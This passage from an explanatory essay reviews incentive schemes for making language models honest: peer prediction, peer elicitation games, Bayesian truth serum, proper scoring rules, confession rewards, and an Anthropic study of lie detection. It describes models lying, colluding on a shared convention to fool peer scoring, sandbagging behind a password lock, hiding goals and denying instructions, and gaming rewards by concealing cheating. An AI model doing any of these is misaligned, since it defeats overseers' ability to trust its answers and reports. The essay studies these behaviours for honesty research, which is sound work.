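The more important comparison for incentives is between a model's score when it lies and the score it would get by being honest while the others stay as they are. With the small scorer, models scored higher overall by being honest, whatever the mix of honest and deceptive models in the group. A liar in a mostly deceptive group could therefore outscore the honest model beside it and still raise its own score by becoming honest. This is encouraging because training could then lead a deceptive group towards honesty one model at a time.

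But the deceptive models in these tests each followed the same instruction separately and could not agree on what to say, so they were not really colluding. Models that learn together might settle on a convention, such as always defending the first option, that makes their answers easy to predict from each other. In the talk, Qiu and colleagues suggest using large, diverse groups to make collusion harder, but describe such measures as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

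They say the same about using large groups to draw out knowledge that only one model has. Peer prediction can't reward such knowledge, as in the forged painting example. Peer prediction would be most useful for supervising models that know more than anyone who could check them, but those models are also the most likely to know things their peers don't.

### Rewarding judges of an answer

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model answers questions and three others judge whether each answer is correct. The judges earn Kong's determinant score, which multiplies the determinants of two tables of their verdicts. After each round, every judge shifts its probabilities towards the verdicts that would have earned more. The method changes only these probabilities, not the models' weights.

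With ten rounds on eight questions at a time, the majority verdict became more accurate on four standard tests:

| Test | Best other method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The first three improvements are substantial for models of about 7 billion parameters. The GPQA result means little, because GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right.

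The judges could easily have improved just by pooling what they knew. On MMLU, their individual accuracies rose from 42%, 46% and 63% to 69%, 69% and 68%, so the two weaker judges gained the most and all three ended up almost equally good. None of them had a reason to lie, so the experiment doesn't show that the payments made a dishonest judge honest.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for the judges and that their learning converges to it. They prove convergence only for judges that start close to a truthful policy and stay close to it. The dominance result relies on Kong's assumption that each judge uses the same strategy on all tasks, but the learning rule adjusts the verdicts on each question separately. A judge could therefore learn to agree with its peers on particular questions whether or not they are right.

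They also assume that the judges' verdicts are independent once we know whether an answer is correct, and justify this by running the models separately. But separate models can still make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar text, and two of the three judges belong to the Qwen family. The determinant score can reward such overlap. Suppose half the answers are correct and each of two judges is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both approve 34% of the answers, both reject 34%, and each kind of disagreement occurs 16% of the time. The determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If they always make the same errors, both approve half the answers and both reject the other half, so the determinant is 0.5² = 0.25. Their average payment depends on the square of the determinant, so identical errors earn them almost eight times as much as independent ones, although the judges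 are no more accurate.

### Using the truth serum to combine answers

The Bayesian truth serum (BTS) has done worse than voting in a direct comparison. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four language models judge 871 items from code reviews and forecast each other's judgements. He then used several variants of BTS, including the surprisingly popular rule, to combine their answers. Every variant was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote. A smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

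The differences are statistically significant but involve very few items. Liu's p-values range from 0.0039 to 0.031. An exact test gives these values when the majority vote is right and BTS is wrong on six to nine items, and the reverse never happens. That would be 0.7% to 1.0% of the 871 items, which fits the gap he reports. BTS therefore seems to have agreed with the majority on almost every item and to have been wrong on the few where they differed.

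This might happen with the surprisingly popular rule, for example. If four models choose between two answers, the rule can overturn a majority only when the vote is three to one. The majority answer then has 75% of the vote, and the rule rejects it if the models' average forecast of its share was higher than that. Models that learned from much the same text usually agree, so they might reasonably forecast 85%, in which case the rule picks the answer of the one model that disagrees. In the question about Philadelphia, the people who disagreed with the majority knew something that the others didn't, but a language model that disagrees with three similar ones may just have made a mistake.

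Liu gives this shared training as one reason for the failure. Another is that a language model's stated confidence is just sampled output and may not reflect a consistent set of beliefs. BTS compares forecasts with votes, so uninformative forecasts can only add noise.

The BTS scores were still useful for judging how much to trust an answer. Every variant reduced the *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21% to 32% compared with the majority vote. Liu suggests that BTS pulls extreme results towards the middle, which sometimes overturns a correct answer but also reduces overconfidence.

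Liu's experiment tests the Bayesian truth serum as a way of combining answers and provides little evidence about how it works as an incentive. The models had nothing to gain from a high score, and Liu points out that they are not strategic agents. Testing the incentive would require training models on the score.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes using the BTS score as the reward in a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The aim is to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the underlying theory, each respondent's private signal is an independent draw from an unknown distribution over the possible answers.

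Repeated answers from a single model fit that description better than answers from four different models, because each is a separate draw from the same distribution. But the distribution describes only how the model tends to answer, so such a reward could at best eliminate sycophancy, without correcting the model's false beliefs.

### Proper scores when developers know the answer

Developers often know the right answers during training, for example to mathematical problems. They can then use a proper scoring rule to reward a model's stated confidence, without needing reports from peers. They have to choose the rule carefully, because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence.

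Suppose a model thinks its best answer has a 0.7 probability of being right, and it is scored only by a quadratic penalty on the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If it gives this answer and honestly states 0.7, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states 0, it receives no penalty. A proper score alone would therefore reward the model for giving useless answers with accurate confidence, much as an expert can gain by steering a firm towards a campaign whose results are easy to predict.

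Adding one point for a correct answer fixes this. If the answer is right with probability p and the model reports p honestly, its average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer it considers most likely and to state its true confidence. The best answer in the example earns 0.49, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0.

With the logarithmic score, the same bonus isn't enough to guarantee that an honest attempt scores best. If the best answer to a hard question has only a 0.2 probability of being correct, the average logarithmic score is −0.50, and the bonus adds 0.2 on average, for a total of −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 again earns 0, which is higher. With the quadratic score, the honest attempt earns 0.04 and remains the better choice.

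Like other training rewards, this one makes honesty optimal only on the questions that the developers score.

### Honesty training without peers

Other methods don't use peer comparisons. OpenAI has tried having a model write a confession after its answer and rewarding the confession separately for honesty. Suppose a model earns a point for an answer that only looks correct because the model cheated. It would have an incentive to hide the cheating if admitting it meant losing the point. With separate rewards, the model keeps the point whatever it confesses, so it loses nothing by admitting what it did.

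The separation has the same purpose as the second-price rule, under which a bid doesn't affect the price the bidder pays. But the scorer has to catch false confessions at least sometimes, or a denial could score as high as an admission.

Researchers at Anthropic compared a range of simpler techniques in a study by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They count a statement as a lie if the model that makes it believes it to be false. They looked for ways to make models lie less in five settings:

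| Setting | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Gives wrong answers when the user seems to intend harm |
| MASK | Lies because a prompt gives it a role with a reason to lie |
| Password lock | Solves mathematical problems badly unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret side constraint | Follows an encrypted instruction and denies it |
| Hidden goal | Exploits the biases of reward models and denies having this goal |

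The first two settings used an ordinary version of Claude, and the other three used versions that researchers had trained to lie or to hide what they could do. As with peer prediction, the techniques could not use the right answers to the test questions, but they could use information about unrelated questions, such as lists of true and false statements or examples of honest behaviour.

The models were honest 27% of the time on average. The best training method was to fine-tune them on honest responses to prompts that encouraged deception, on topics unrelated to the tests. This raised the average to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. More complicated methods, including some that read or altered the models' internal activity, did worse.

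These results are hard to compare with those of Qiu and colleagues because the two groups used different models and different kinds of lies. In two of Anthropic's settings, it isn't clear how peer prediction could help. Only the model being questioned has information about its hidden goal or the encrypted instruction it followed, so an unrelated model's answers can't reveal either. Copies of the model would have the same information, but they would also have the same training to deny it, so their denials would match and predict each other perfectly.

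Anthropic's fine-tuning has a different weakness. It doesn't reward the model for honesty on the questions that matter, so it works only if honesty carries over to those questions from the training examples. In these tests it carried over partly, and about a third of the responses were still dishonest with the best combination of training and prompting.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies after the fact by showing a model its own statements and asking whether they were true. Given a random lie and a random honest statement, this method rated the lie as more suspicious about 82% of the time. Using the honesty-trained model as the detector raised this to 88%.

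It is not always clear whether a false answer is a lie. The password-locked model had learned to imitate a weaker model whenever the password was missing, so its wrong solutions might have been honest mistakes. To test this, Wang and colleagues had it continue the conversation after giving a solution. It labelled 77% of its wrong solutions as wrong, which suggests that many of them were not honest mistakes, but it also labelled 40% of its correct solutions as wrong.
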